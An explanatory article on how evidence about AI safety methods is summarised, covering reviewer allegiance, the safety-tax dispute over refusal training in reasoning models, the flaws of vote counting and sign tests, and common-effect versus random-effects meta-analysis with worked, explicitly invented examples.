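# Reviewer allegiance and vote counting in summaries of evidence on AI safety methods

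## How evidence on AI safety methods is summarised

A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or easier to oversee. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on such methods, so most people learn the results from summaries such as survey articles, an international report, documents from AI developers and forum posts. A summary of contested research can mislead if its author is committed to one of the methods under review, or if the author counts the studies for and against a method without measuring the size of their effects. Most measurements of the first problem come from psychotherapy and medicine, and few come from AI research.

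### One question, two answers

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether training a language model to refuse dangerous requests reduces its harmful answers, and whether it makes the model worse at anything else. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested this on reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They trained the model s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, gave it 1,000 harmful prompts it had not seen, and had another model judge the answers. Before the training, 60.4% of the answers were harmful. Afterwards, 0.8% were harmful when the training examples came from DirectRefusal, a set of short, fixed refusals that the team had put together itself, and 30.8% when they came from SafeChain, another group's set, in which the model reasons at length first.

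Both datasets lowered the accuracy of s1.1-32B. Its average across three benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) fell from 63.4% correct to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The team repeated the test on two more models, using only GPQA, a benchmark of expert-level multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Harmful answers: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | GPQA accuracy: before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
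|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% | 58.59% | 35.35% | 51.52% |
| DeepSeek32B | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% | 55.56% | 40.40% | 54.55% |
| LIMO32B | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 49.49% | 34.85% | 41.41% |

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models on their data and reported that the models became safer and kept their performance on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. Huang and colleagues say their result contradicts this. A regulator who has read neither paper depends on a reviewer's summary of them.

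### The terms

The experiment on s1.1-32B is a *primary study*, a single experiment or evaluation that produces data. Its *baseline*, the alternative to which researchers compare a method, is the reasoning model before safety training. A different baseline could reverse the conclusion. The ordinary chat model on which s1.1-32B is built gave harmful answers to only 16.7% of the prompts, so the SafeChain version, at 30.8%, looks more dangerous by comparison.

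An *effect size* measures how much a method changes an outcome. After SafeChain training, s1.1-32B's harmful answers fell from 604 to 308 out of 1,000, a drop of 29.6 percentage points. The effect can also be expressed as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a harmful answer after training (308 to 692) divided by the odds before (604 to 396), or 0.29.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, given that chance decided which prompts were in the test. Treating the two runs of 1,000 prompts as independent samples gives a standard error of about 2.1 points for the 29.6-point fall. By convention, a result has *statistical significance* when a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the method did nothing, which means the estimate is roughly two or more standard errors from zero. The fall on s1.1-32B is about fourteen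 standard errors from zero. On LIMO32B, SafeChain was followed by a rise of one point with a standard error of two, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Significance depends on the size of both the effect and the test. One of the three reasoning benchmarks, AIME24, has only 30 competition problems. The SafeChain version of s1.1-32B scored 30% on it and the untrained version scored 40%, a difference of three problems, with a standard error of about 12 points. That loss is not significant, but a test of 30 problems could easily miss a real loss. AIME24 also makes up a third of the average accuracy quoted above. All these standard errors cover only the variation from the choice of questions, and repeating the training would add more.

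Reviews differ in how they find and combine primary studies. In a *narrative review*, the author weighs the studies by judgement, with no stated rule for combining them. In a typical passage, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that "inevitably" follows from safety training, and cites a handful of papers in support, including *Safety Tax*. In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the trade-off "seems" unavoidable in the training sequence they studied, and they reported that DeepSeek32B lost only one point on GPQA after training on SafeChain.

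A *systematic review* searches for, selects and assesses studies by rules stated in advance. A *meta-analysis* combines effect sizes from several studies statistically, with more weight on the precise ones. *AutoSynthesis* (2026), for instance, describes software that carried out a meta-analysis of whether language models persuade people better than humans do. The pooled difference was 0.143 on a scale where 1 is a standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. (The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.)

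*Researcher allegiance* is the commitment of a primary study's authors to one of the methods they test. SafeChain's inventors have it towards SafeChain, and the team behind *Safety Tax* may have some towards DirectRefusal, which it offers as an alternative. *Reviewer allegiance* is the commitment of a review's authors to a method or conclusion under review. It also appears on a small scale in the background sections of technical papers. *SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reviews earlier ways of making reasoning models safe, finds that they generalise poorly to adversarial inputs, damage reasoning and rely on crude reward signals, and then presents a new method designed to fix all three problems. The criticisms may well be right, but a reader should know that they come from the developers of a competing method.

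### Where the summaries appear

Academic surveys are the most familiar kind of summary. Developers' reports on their own models and safeguards combine test results with the company's interpretation of them. Researchers also post overviews, without peer review, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Governments have their own summary, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its second edition is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

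More than 30 people, led by a chair, lead writers and chapter leads, wrote that report from evidence published before December 2025. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went for review to a panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to senior advisers, and to representatives of civil society and industry (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI). The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate. The account of this process covers who wrote and reviewed the report but gives no databases, search terms or rules for including a study. The report is therefore a narrative review by the definitions above, though it had far more reviewers than most.

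Its treatment of safeguards fits that description. A long table gives a verdict on each safeguard in words, with no effect sizes. It describes adversarial training, in which developers train a model to withstand attacks, as "an effective method" with remaining robustness problems. It describes content filters as "very effective" against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. A policymaker cannot tell from the table whether "very effective" filters cut harmful answers by half or by 99%.

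Bengio and colleagues help readers identify one kind of allegiance by putting an asterisk beside every reference that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors affiliated with one. The asterisk shows only company affiliation, so *SafeChain*, an academic paper in which the inventors test their own data, would not have one.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* by explicit rules. They searched two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a form of "safe", "robust" or "align" and a term for some stage of a system's life. The search closed on 1 November 2023. To catch influential preprints, they also followed citations from 11 well-known papers. The indexes yielded 2,666 papers and the citations 117. They screened titles and abstracts,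 then full texts, and kept 383 papers after excluding those that were not mainly about AI, were not clearly motivated by safety or applied only to one narrow domain.

The reviewers labelled each of the 383 papers by the risk it addresses and the kind of work it contains, then counted the labels. They pooled no effects. The largest group of papers concerns noisy data and outliers, and about a tenth present theoretical algorithms with proofs. These counts show where researchers have put their effort, but do not show whether any of the methods work. The reviewers acknowledge that they searched on only one date, included few preprints, and included nothing from the forums, which they call central to some communities. The search date alone rules the review out for our regulator, since OpenAI released the first large reasoning model ten months after the search closed.

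### Why safety studies are hard to combine

In a more recent systematic review, *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) screened 2,207 records on the evaluation and safety of language models and included 373 studies. They compared the studies in prose because they judged that the benchmarks, assumptions about attackers and automatic judges differed too much for a pooled effect to be meaningful.

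The dispute over SafeChain illustrates most of the difficulties in summarising this evidence. The two teams used different models, reasoning benchmarks and judges. Automatic judges also make mistakes. When Jiang and colleagues compared four of them with human labels on 272 responses, agreement ranged from 70.2% to 88.2%.

The choice of harmful prompts matters at least as much. In the same paper, a model called QwQ gave safe answers to 97.1% of the prompts in one collection and 64.0% in another, which consists of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The outcome measure can also change the result, even when the model, prompts and judge stay the same. When the team drew five answers to each prompt from the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, 60.0% of the answers were safe, but all five answers were safe for only 33.3% of the prompts. Both measures are legitimate,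 but a reviewer who takes one from this study and the other from the next will report a difference between methods that comes from how safe answers were counted.

The favourable result on SafeChain comes from its inventors and the unfavourable one from outsiders, which is consistent with allegiance, but the two studies also differ in other ways. The outsiders used only 1,000 of the SafeChain examples. They also suggest a technical explanation for part of the variation in their own results, because the examples came from a DeepSeek model and the DeepSeek model they tested lost the least accuracy, though it also gained less safety than s1.1-32B. With so many differences between the studies, we can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to the inventors' stake in the method.

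Missing information also makes studies hard to combine. A meta-analysis needs a standard error for every study, but in an earlier review of 445 articles on benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A reviewer can work out an approximate standard error for a simple failure rate on a known number of prompts, as above, but often cannot do so for an average over several benchmarks or a score from a judge. Developers also replace their models, so by the time a method has enough studies to combine, many of the results may describe systems that few people still use.

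### One label, several quantities

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of an "alignment tax", also called the safety tax, to 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, and describes it in general terms as the possibility that a model may be weaker after safety training than before. Later papers use the term for quite different numbers, so a reviewer who collects studies by their label can end up grouping those numbers together.

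*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the score on a general test suite before safety training minus the score after it, so the tax is negative if the model improves. Sun and colleagues count only reasoning tasks and set the tax to zero whenever performance rises. If one model gains four points and another loses four, the average tax is zero under the first rule and two points under the second. A reviewer who pooled figures calculated the second way would therefore find a tax even where safety training had no effect on average.

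*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports the alignment tax on three narrow tasks over eight training runs. Scores fell by 0.55 on extracting information (a loss the paper calls undetectable), 3.52 on producing structured data, and 30.16 on routing. The mean loss, 11.4, is not close to any of the three. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the tax includes both the loss of capability and the trouble of implementing a method, which has no natural unit.

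Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, uses the phrase in another sense, to mean a loss of variety in a model's answers. He asked a model each of 790 questions ten times and counted the questions for which all ten answers were effectively the same. The share was 40% when he grouped answers by overlapping word pairs and 79% when he grouped them by a numerical measure of similar meaning. The loss matters because disagreement between repeated answers is a common sign that a model is unsure. A summary stating that "several studies confirm an alignment tax" would count this result together with results on mathematics and routing, even though it is not a drop in test scores.

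### Looking for a meta-analysis

Three searches of arXiv, the preprint server where much AI safety research first appears, found no meta-analysis from 2025 onwards that combines independent studies of a technical safety method. One may still exist, because the searches would have missed older papers, journal articles and papers with unusual wording.

There are meta-analyses of other questions about language models. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) pools studies from education, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments on persuasion. The closest one found to a meta-analysis of a safety method was *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), which pools the effects of fine-tuning across several models. Those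 results all come from the paper's own experiments, so pooling them can show whether an effect holds from one model to another, but not whether another team would find it.

The persuasion studies make the case against pooling seem less conclusive, because they also differ in model, topic and design, and researchers still combined them. The combined results had high heterogeneity, meaning variation between the true effects beyond what chance explains. In *AutoSynthesis*, heterogeneity accounted for about 88% of the variation between results. Ulurmak and Kurban had good reason not to give a single number for eight broad lines of research. A single number might be possible for a narrower question, such as how much refusal training lowers the share of harmful answers on one set of prompts, but the searches found no attempt to calculate one.

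## Why counting studies misleads

Reviewers who have no pooled effect size to report often use *vote counting*, which means reporting how many studies came out for a method and how many against it. Those who count by statistical significance count a study for the method only if its result is significantly positive. Those who count by direction include any result on the favourable side of zero. Counting by significance can produce errors that get worse as studies are added. Counting by direction avoids that problem, but both approaches ignore the size of every effect.

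Many counts are informal, and people may make them without noticing. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for systematic reviews of health care, lists "most studies found" and "few studies" among the usual wordings. Readers often cannot tell from such a phrase what made a study count as a success. Machine-learning authors do something similar when they report how many benchmarks a new method wins.

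### Counting by significance

*Accumulating evidence* (Light and Smith, 1971), an article on contradictory findings in education research, describes the standard rule for vote counting. The reviewer sorts studies by whether their results are significantly positive, significantly negative, or not significant, then takes the result of the largest group as the answer.

Vote counting treats a non-significant result as a vote for "no effect", when it may only mean that the study was small. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a section of an online statistics textbook, illustrates this with three imaginary trials of ibuprofen for depressive symptoms. In all three, symptoms are 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations lower with ibuprofen, but only the largest trial's result is significant. "No effect" therefore wins by two votes to one, although the three estimates are nearly the same. A reader who started with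 the significant trial and then counted votes would lose confidence in the effect after seeing the other two, even though they support it.

How often this happens depends on *power*, the probability that a study gives a significant result when the effect is real. Suppose that 20 people check a language model's answers with an oversight tool and 20 others check them without it. Suppose also that the tool really raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a small to moderate effect.

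With *n* people in each arm (each of the groups under comparison), the standard error of a standardised difference is roughly √(2/n). For 20 people per arm that is 0.316, so a true effect of 0.3 is 0.3/0.316, or 0.95, standard errors above zero. The estimate must reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so sampling error must add at least 1.01. Under a normal approximation this happens about 16% of the time, which is the study's power.

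When several teams run the same experiment and a reviewer counts the results, each study falls into one of three groups: significantly positive, significantly negative or non-significant. To win, a group must hold at least more than a third of the studies. With 10 studies, at least four must be significantly positive, and the probability of this is about 6%. With 30 studies, at least 11 must be, and the probability falls to 0.4%. In practice the positive group needs more than this minimum, because most of the other studies will be non-significant. With 10 studies, it needs six to win outright, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

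Adding studies makes the answer worse because the share that are significant varies less as their number grows. Chance can push the share above a third in a small collection, but in a large one it will be close to 16%, and the reviewer will conclude with growing confidence that a useful tool does nothing. More generally, Hedges and Olkin proved in *Vote-counting methods in research synthesis* (1980) that if the power of each study is below the share the rule requires, the probability of detecting a true effect goes to zero as the number of studies increases. Viechtbauer (2016), in the slides for a talk on meta-analysis, summarises this result by calling the method inconsistent when power is low.

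The problem doesn't arise when studies are large enough. In the example, extra studies would improve a reviewer's chances only if each arm had at least 52 people under the one-third version, or about 86 under the full rule. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

A reviewer who pools the ten small studies does much better. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.316/√10, or 0.1, so the true effect is three standard errors from zero and the reviewer detects it about 85% of the time. With 30 studies, the figure is above 99.9%. These calculations assume that the true effect is the same in every study. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* shows that, under this assumption, a pooled estimate always has more power than any single study in it.

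Replacing significance tests with another statistic does not necessarily help, because the problem comes from judging each study separately. *Bayesian evidence synthesis as a flexible alternative to meta-analysis* reports simulations with a true standardised effect of 0.2, for which a study needs 788 participants to have 80% power. With smaller studies, meta-analysis detected the effect more often as studies accumulated, though its success rate was rather low with fewer than 30 studies. Bayesian evidence synthesis is used to assess which hypothesis best describes each individual study. When the choice was between an effect and no effect, and the true effects varied little, it rarely favoured the correct hypothesis, because each small study gave more support to "no effect".

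Counting by significance can also suggest a benefit where none exists. In another example from *Why vote-counting is bad*, two small trials with 50 participants between them find large, significant effects, and a third with 550 participants finds an effect close to zero, so the vote is two to one in favor of a benefit.

A reviewer who scores a paper by its best result is more likely to credit a false benefit when the paper reports many results. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* criticises a human factors review by Endsley (2019) for scoring measures of situation awareness this way. A measure earned a full point from a paper if at least one effect was significant in the expected direction, half a point if the best effect was marginally significant, and zero otherwise. If a useless method goes through ten independent tests, the chance of at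 least one significantly favourable result is about 22%. Papers on safety training often report several models, attacks and benchmarks, so a reviewer who scored each paper by its best result would make the same mistake.

### Counting by direction

To count by direction properly, a reviewer classes each study as favourable or unfavourable according to which side of zero its estimate falls on, ignoring the estimate's significance and size. If the method has no effect in any study, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative. The *sign test* gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

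If a method had no effect, nine or more of ten studies would fall on the same side about 2% of the time, so nine positive results are evidence of an effect. Eight are not enough by the usual 5% standard, because a split of eight to two or more uneven would occur 11% of the time.

In the oversight example, a true effect of 0.3 gives each study of 20 people per arm an 83% chance of a positive estimate, so the probability of nine or ten positives among ten studies is about 47%. Counting by direction therefore works far better than counting by significance, but far worse than pooling. It also improves as studies accumulate.

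| Number of studies | More than a third significantly positive | Sign test | Pooled effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 47% | 85% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 98% | over 99.9% |

*Probability of detecting a true standardised effect of 0.3 with 20 people per arm.*

A count of directions even contains some information about the size of the effect, provided that the reviewer knows how large the studies were. A study's estimate is positive with probability p = Φ(δ/√(2/n)), where δ is the true standardised effect and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard errors into a probability. Solving for δ gives

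δ = Φ⁻¹(p) · √(2/n)

with the observed share of positive studies in place of p. If eight studies in ten are positive, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84. With 20 people per arm, the estimated effect is 0.84 × 0.316, or about 0.27. With 200 per arm it is 0.84 × 0.1, or about 0.08. The same score of eight to two can thus come from a modest effect or from one that hardly matters, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which.

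The estimate can also change a great deal if a single study lands just on the other side of zero. With 20 people per arm, seven positive studies in ten would imply an effect of 0.17, nine would imply 0.41, and ten would imply an infinite effect. If eight in ten are positive, the 95% confidence interval for the share of positive studies runs from 49% to 94%, which translates into effects from roughly zero to 0.50. Pooling the effect sizes of the same ten studies would give an interval of about 0.2 either side of the estimate. The formula also assumes studies of equal size with the same true effect, which reviewers seldom have.

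### What Cochrane allows

McKenzie and Brennan call counting studies by statistical significance "unacceptable". They also reject counts based on subjective rules that mix direction, significance and size. For instance, one review of quality improvement training for clinicians used significance where the papers reported it and otherwise treated any difference above 10% as an effect. McKenzie and Brennan accept counting by direction when reviewers cannot combine effect sizes.

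Their worked example concerns women's satisfaction with midwife-led care. It is loosely based on a real review, but they invented the data. Three of 15 trials give no direction, and ten of the other 12 favour midwife-led care. That is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95%, and the sign test gives a P value of 0.039. (The P value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the care made no difference.)

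The chapter also analyses the same 15 trials under different assumptions about how much their authors had reported. It does not apply Light and Smith's rule, but a reader can do so using the P values in its tables.

| Way of summarising | Trials used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count by significance | 15 | 4 significantly positive, 11 not significant, so "no effect" wins |
| Count by direction | 12 | 10 positive, P = 0.039 |
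| Combined P values | 13 | evidence of an effect in at least one trial, P < 0.001 |
| Median effect | 15 | odds ratio of 1.32 in favour of midwife-led care |

Only the last row indicates how much difference the care makes. The odds ratios also show that the apparent benefit comes largely from the weaker trials. They range from 0.90 to 1.23 in the five trials at low risk of bias (those with few flaws in design or conduct that could distort the result) and from 1.5 to 2.3 in the four at high risk. Counting trials by direction hides most of this difference, because three of the four usable low-risk trials and all four high-risk trials are favourable.

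The argument for counting directions anyway is that authors often report too little for any other method. When McKenzie and Brennan reduce their example to minimal reporting, five of the 15 trials give an effect with a measure of its precision, and 12 give a direction. Pooling only those five would leave out most of the evidence, including trials that a direction count could use, and the five could well be unrepresentative if researchers report their favourable results more fully.

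In *Vote-Counting Procedures in Meta-Analysis*, Bushman and Wang (2009) recommend calculating effect sizes wherever the data permit, using vote counts for the remaining studies, and then combining the two estimates. They recommend using a vote count alone only if no study contains enough information for an effect size. *Does opioid therapy enhance quality of life*, a review of treatment for chronic pain, similarly used both a vote count and a meta-analysis. The reviewers expected incomplete reporting to rule some studies out of the meta-analysis, so they also counted the direction of the difference between opioid and placebo, whether or not it was significant.

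*On the benefits of systematic reviews for wildlife parasitology* is stricter and advises against ever using vote counting, though it objects mainly to tallies of statistical significance. It suggests that reviewers who cannot pool results describe overall trends with tables and figures. McKenzie and Brennan warn that this alternative also has risks. A reviewer who describes results one by one may give some of them more prominence than they deserve, and readers left without a synthesis may start counting for themselves.

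In AI safety, incomplete reporting justifies counting the directions of effects less often than it first appears. Many papers omit standard errors but give failure rates or scores. When only the precision of the estimates is missing, the Cochrane chapter suggests reporting the median and range of the effects, which preserves information about their size. Counting directions is more useful when teams have measured similar outcomes on scales that reviewers cannot convert into one another.

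Variety among the studies is also not a reason to count them rather than pool their results. McKenzie and Brennan observe that objecting to pooling because studies are too diverse applies equally to the alternatives. If Ulurmak and Kurban were right that the language-model studies in their review differ too much for a pooled effect to be meaningful, a count of those studies would not be meaningful either.

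### Disputes about the sign test

Nikolakopoulos (2020), in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence*, argues that the sign test is inappropriate for direction counts. He rejects the two-sided version used above, which tests for both benefit and harm. If reviewers must test for significance, he would accept a one-sided version, which tests for only one of these, provided they interpret it with great caution. The test uses the binomial distribution, which requires every study to have the same probability of a positive result. But that probability depends on the study's sample size and true effect. A large study of a harmful method will almost always come out negative, while a small study of a slightly helpful one has only slightly more than an even chance of coming out positive.

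He illustrates this with 12 hypothetical studies, the same number as in Cochrane's example. Ten have a small positive true effect, so each has a 55% chance of a positive estimate. The other two have a negative true effect and only a 5% chance of a positive estimate. Although the method helps in ten of the 12 settings, the sign test is five times as likely to indicate harm as benefit (2.5% against 0.5%). The true share of settings in which the method helps falls within the usual 95% confidence intervals only about 12% of the time.

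Nikolakopoulos acknowledges that his scenarios are extreme, and the average effect in this one could well be negative, so it is debatable whether a reviewer should want to find a benefit. His argument also doesn't rule out using the test to check the hypothesis that a method does nothing in any study. Under that hypothesis, each study is equally likely to come out positive or negative, whatever its size, so a lopsided count is evidence against it. But a reviewer who observes ten positives in 12 studies cannot infer that the method helps in about 83% of settings, and a more even count does not show that it fails to help.

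Hilton Boon and Thomson (2020), in *The effect direction plot revisited*, present a way to display results that does not depend on significance tests. An *effect direction plot* is a table with a row for each study and a column for each type of outcome. An upward arrow means improvement, a downward arrow means deterioration, and a sideways arrow means no change or conflicting results. Larger arrows indicate larger samples, and the colour of the row indicates the quality of the study. In the original version, statistical significance helped determine the arrows, but Hilton Boon and Thomson removed it to comply with Cochrane's guidance.

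When a study has several results for one type of outcome, the reviewer gives it an upward or downward arrow only if at least 70% of them point the same way. The cut-off affects the verdict. If a safety method reduced harmful answers under six attacks and increased them under four, the reviewer would count the study as a success under a simple majority rule but give it a sideways arrow under the 70% rule.

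Hilton Boon and Thomson tried the revised plot on studies of warmer, more energy-efficient housing. Nine of ten studies reported better housing conditions and one was unclear, which gives a sign test P value of 0.004. For both general and respiratory health, five studies were positive and one was negative, but one general health study was unclear, compared with four for respiratory health. The sign test leaves out unclear studies, so it gives both outcomes the same P value of 0.22, although the respiratory results are more mixed. They warn about a more serious case in which eight of 20 studies are positive, one is negative and 11 are unclear. The sign test uses only the nine clear studies and gives a P value of 0.04, even though fewer than half of the 20 found a clear benefit.

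They also say reviewers should not use the test if they suspect publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often. If failures go unpublished, even a useless method would look better than chance. This is a serious restriction in AI safety, where nobody has a complete register of the experiments teams have run.

### What a count leaves out of a safety decision

A regulator could not learn the size of an effect from even a perfect count of positive and negative results. Huang and colleagues trained three reasoning models to refuse dangerous requests, using each of two sets of training examples, DirectRefusal and SafeChain. Accuracy on the GPQA benchmark fell for all three models with both sets, so a count gives each set three losses out of three. But the losses were between 15 and 23 percentage points with DirectRefusal and between one and eight with SafeChain,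 and a developer might accept the smaller losses and reject the larger ones. A count would also record both sets as improving the safety of s1.1-32B, although DirectRefusal made it far safer than SafeChain did.

Rare and severe harms are even harder to detect by counting studies. A safeguard might, through some flaw, raise the rate at which a model gives real help with building a lethal weapon from 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests to 10 in 10,000. If ten teams each tested the model on 1,000 such requests with the safeguard and 1,000 without it, a typical team would see one severe failure with the safeguard and none without.

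About a third of the teams would see no failure in either condition, so their studies would have no direction and would drop out of the sign test. To reach significance, a team would need about six failures with the safeguard and none without it, and fewer than one team in a thousand would see that. A reviewer counting by significance would therefore almost certainly report that all ten studies found no significant increase in harm. Yet the ten teams together would see, on average, about ten severe failures with the safeguard and one without. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time.

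Counting also gives every outcome the same weight. Suppose the same safeguard lowers the rate of mildly harmful answers from 5% to 4%. Nine published studies measure mild harm, and one very large study measures severe harm. The score is nine to one in favour, with a P value of 0.02 on the sign test. But over 10,000 requests of each type, the safeguard prevents 100 mild failures and causes nine severe ones. It does more harm than good if a severe failure is more than about eleven times as bad as a mild one, and help with a lethal weapon is surely worse than that. A regulator who has both rates must still judge how bad each failure is, but can then weigh the benefit against the harm, which isn't possible with only the nine-to-one score.

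## Pooling effect sizes, and what pooling cannot repair

A pooled effect size estimates how large an effect is, which a vote count does not. But the estimate depends on what the reviewer assumes about the differences between studies, and no weighting scheme can recover unpublished results.

### Five invented studies

In an invented example, five teams test the same safety method. Four of them send 50 harmful prompts to a model without the method and another 50 to the model with it, then count harmful answers as failures. The fifth team uses 2,000 prompts in each arm.

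| Study | Failures without | Failures with | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Variance | Weight (1/variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 0.76 | −0.272 | 0.274 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 12 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.70 | −0.364 | 0.245 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 9 of 50 | 7 of 50 | 0.74 | −0.299 | 0.302 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 0.78 | −0.251 | 0.252 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 200 of 2,000 | 260 of 2,000 | 1.34 | +0.296 | 0.010 | 100.2 |

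An odds ratio below 1 favours the method. Reviewers pool its natural logarithm, because on that scale halving the odds of failure (−0.69) and doubling them (+0.69) are equally far from no effect. If *a* of *n* answers fail with the method and *c* of *n* fail without it, then

log odds ratio = ln[a/(n − a)] − ln[c/(n − c)]

variance = 1/a + 1/(n − a) + 1/c + 1/(n − c)

The variance is the square of the standard error. In study 1 it is 1/8 + 1/42 + 1/10 + 1/40, or 0.274, and the two terms for failures, 1/8 and 1/10, add up to 0.225. Precision therefore depends mainly on how many failures a study produces, and a test with thousands of prompts can still be imprecise if failures are rare.

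A reviewer who counts the direction of each result would report that four of the five studies favour the method. A reviewer who counts by significance would find four non-significant results and one significantly unfavourable result, and would conclude that the method has no effect.

### Common-effect and random-effects models

A *common-effect* model, also called a fixed-effect model, assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and that only chance separates the results. As Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, the Cochrane handbook's chapter on pooling, the usual weight is the inverse of the variance, because this makes the pooled estimate as precise as possible. With *y* for each study's log odds ratio and *w* for its weight,

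pooled effect = Σwy / Σw

standard error = 1/√Σw

In the example, the weighted sum is 25.23 and the total weight is 115.25, which gives a pooled log odds ratio of 0.219 with a standard error of 0.093. This converts to an odds ratio of 1.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 1.49, so on this analysis the method does harm.

The assumption of a single true effect is often hard to defend. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, looked at 31 Cochrane reviews of health care that did not use a random-effects model. In 26 of them, the studies showed potentially moderate or large heterogeneity, which the reviewers ignored without justification, so their confidence intervals were too narrow.

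A *random-effects* model lets the true effect vary. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, a set of training slides for its review software, writes the result of study *i* as

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + εᵢ

where μ is the mean of the true effects, uᵢ is the distance of this study's true effect from that mean, and εᵢ is sampling error. The variance of the u's is the *between-study variance*, τ². The reviewer adds it to each study's own variance, so the weight becomes 1/(variance + τ²).

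The reviewer has to estimate τ² from the results. The oldest common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from Q, the weighted sum of squared distances between the results and the common-effect estimate. If chance alone separated *k* studies, Q would average k − 1. The method turns any excess into a variance:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σw − Σw²/Σw]

Here Q is 4.63 against an expected 4, and τ² is 0.63/27.6, or 0.023. The new weights give a pooled odds ratio of 1.12, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.50, so on this analysis the evidence is inconclusive.

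That interval describes uncertainty about the mean of the true effects. With enough studies it can become very narrow even when the effects themselves vary widely, and Deeks and colleagues warn that readers often mistake it for the range of effects. A *prediction interval* estimates that range:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the pooled log odds ratio, SE is its standard error, and t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom (2.78 for five studies). The example gives odds ratios from 0.62 to 2.02. In a new setting similar to these five, the method might cut the odds of failure by more than a third or double them.

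### Why the summaries disagree

Cochrane's software now uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML) by default instead of DerSimonian and Laird's method. REML estimates τ² as the value that best accounts for the results, after allowing for the mean also being an estimate. In the example, REML triples τ² to 0.069 and moves the odds ratio to 1.01. The summaries use the same data but give the large study different weights.

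| Summary | Weight of study 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count of directions | 20% | 4 to 1 in favour |
| Unweighted mean | 20% | 0.84 |
| Random effects, REML | 51% | 1.01 (0.68 to 1.50) |
| Random effects, DerSimonian–Laird | 69% | 1.12 (0.83 to 1.50) |
| Common effect | 87% | 1.24 (1.04 to 1.49) |

Adding the same τ² to every variance hardly changes the weight of a small study, whose variance is already large, but it greatly reduces the weight of a precise one. This makes sense because, if true effects vary between settings, a study with 2,000 prompts per arm measures the effect precisely in one setting but provides little information about the others. Deeks and colleagues say that the choice of method for estimating τ² seldom makes much difference to the pooled effect. The choice matters here because the four small studies all disagree with the large one.

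Testing for heterogeneity would not settle which model to use. The usual test, based on Q, finds no clear evidence that the studies' effects differ (P = 0.33), but Deeks and colleagues say reviewers should never choose a model this way, because the test has little power with few or small studies. Comparing the four small studies with study 5 does suggest a difference. Pooled by themselves, the small studies give an odds ratio of 0.74, which is 2.1 standard errors from the result of study 5, although a comparison chosen after seeing the results deserves less trust.

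When small studies give systematically different results from large ones, Deeks and colleagues regard both models as problematic. They suggest reporting both results or neither, or testing what happens without the small studies. They also discourage prediction intervals in that situation. For the regulator, the four-to-one vote count is the least useful summary. The sensible reading is that study 5, at three standard errors from zero, provides good evidence of harm in its own setting, while the small studies are too imprecise to show a benefit anywhere. Their pooled interval runs from 0.45 to 1.23.

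### People and AI systems working together

Human oversight is a safety method, so it matters whether a person and an AI system together outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expresses the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, which corrects the standardised difference for a small upward bias in small samples.

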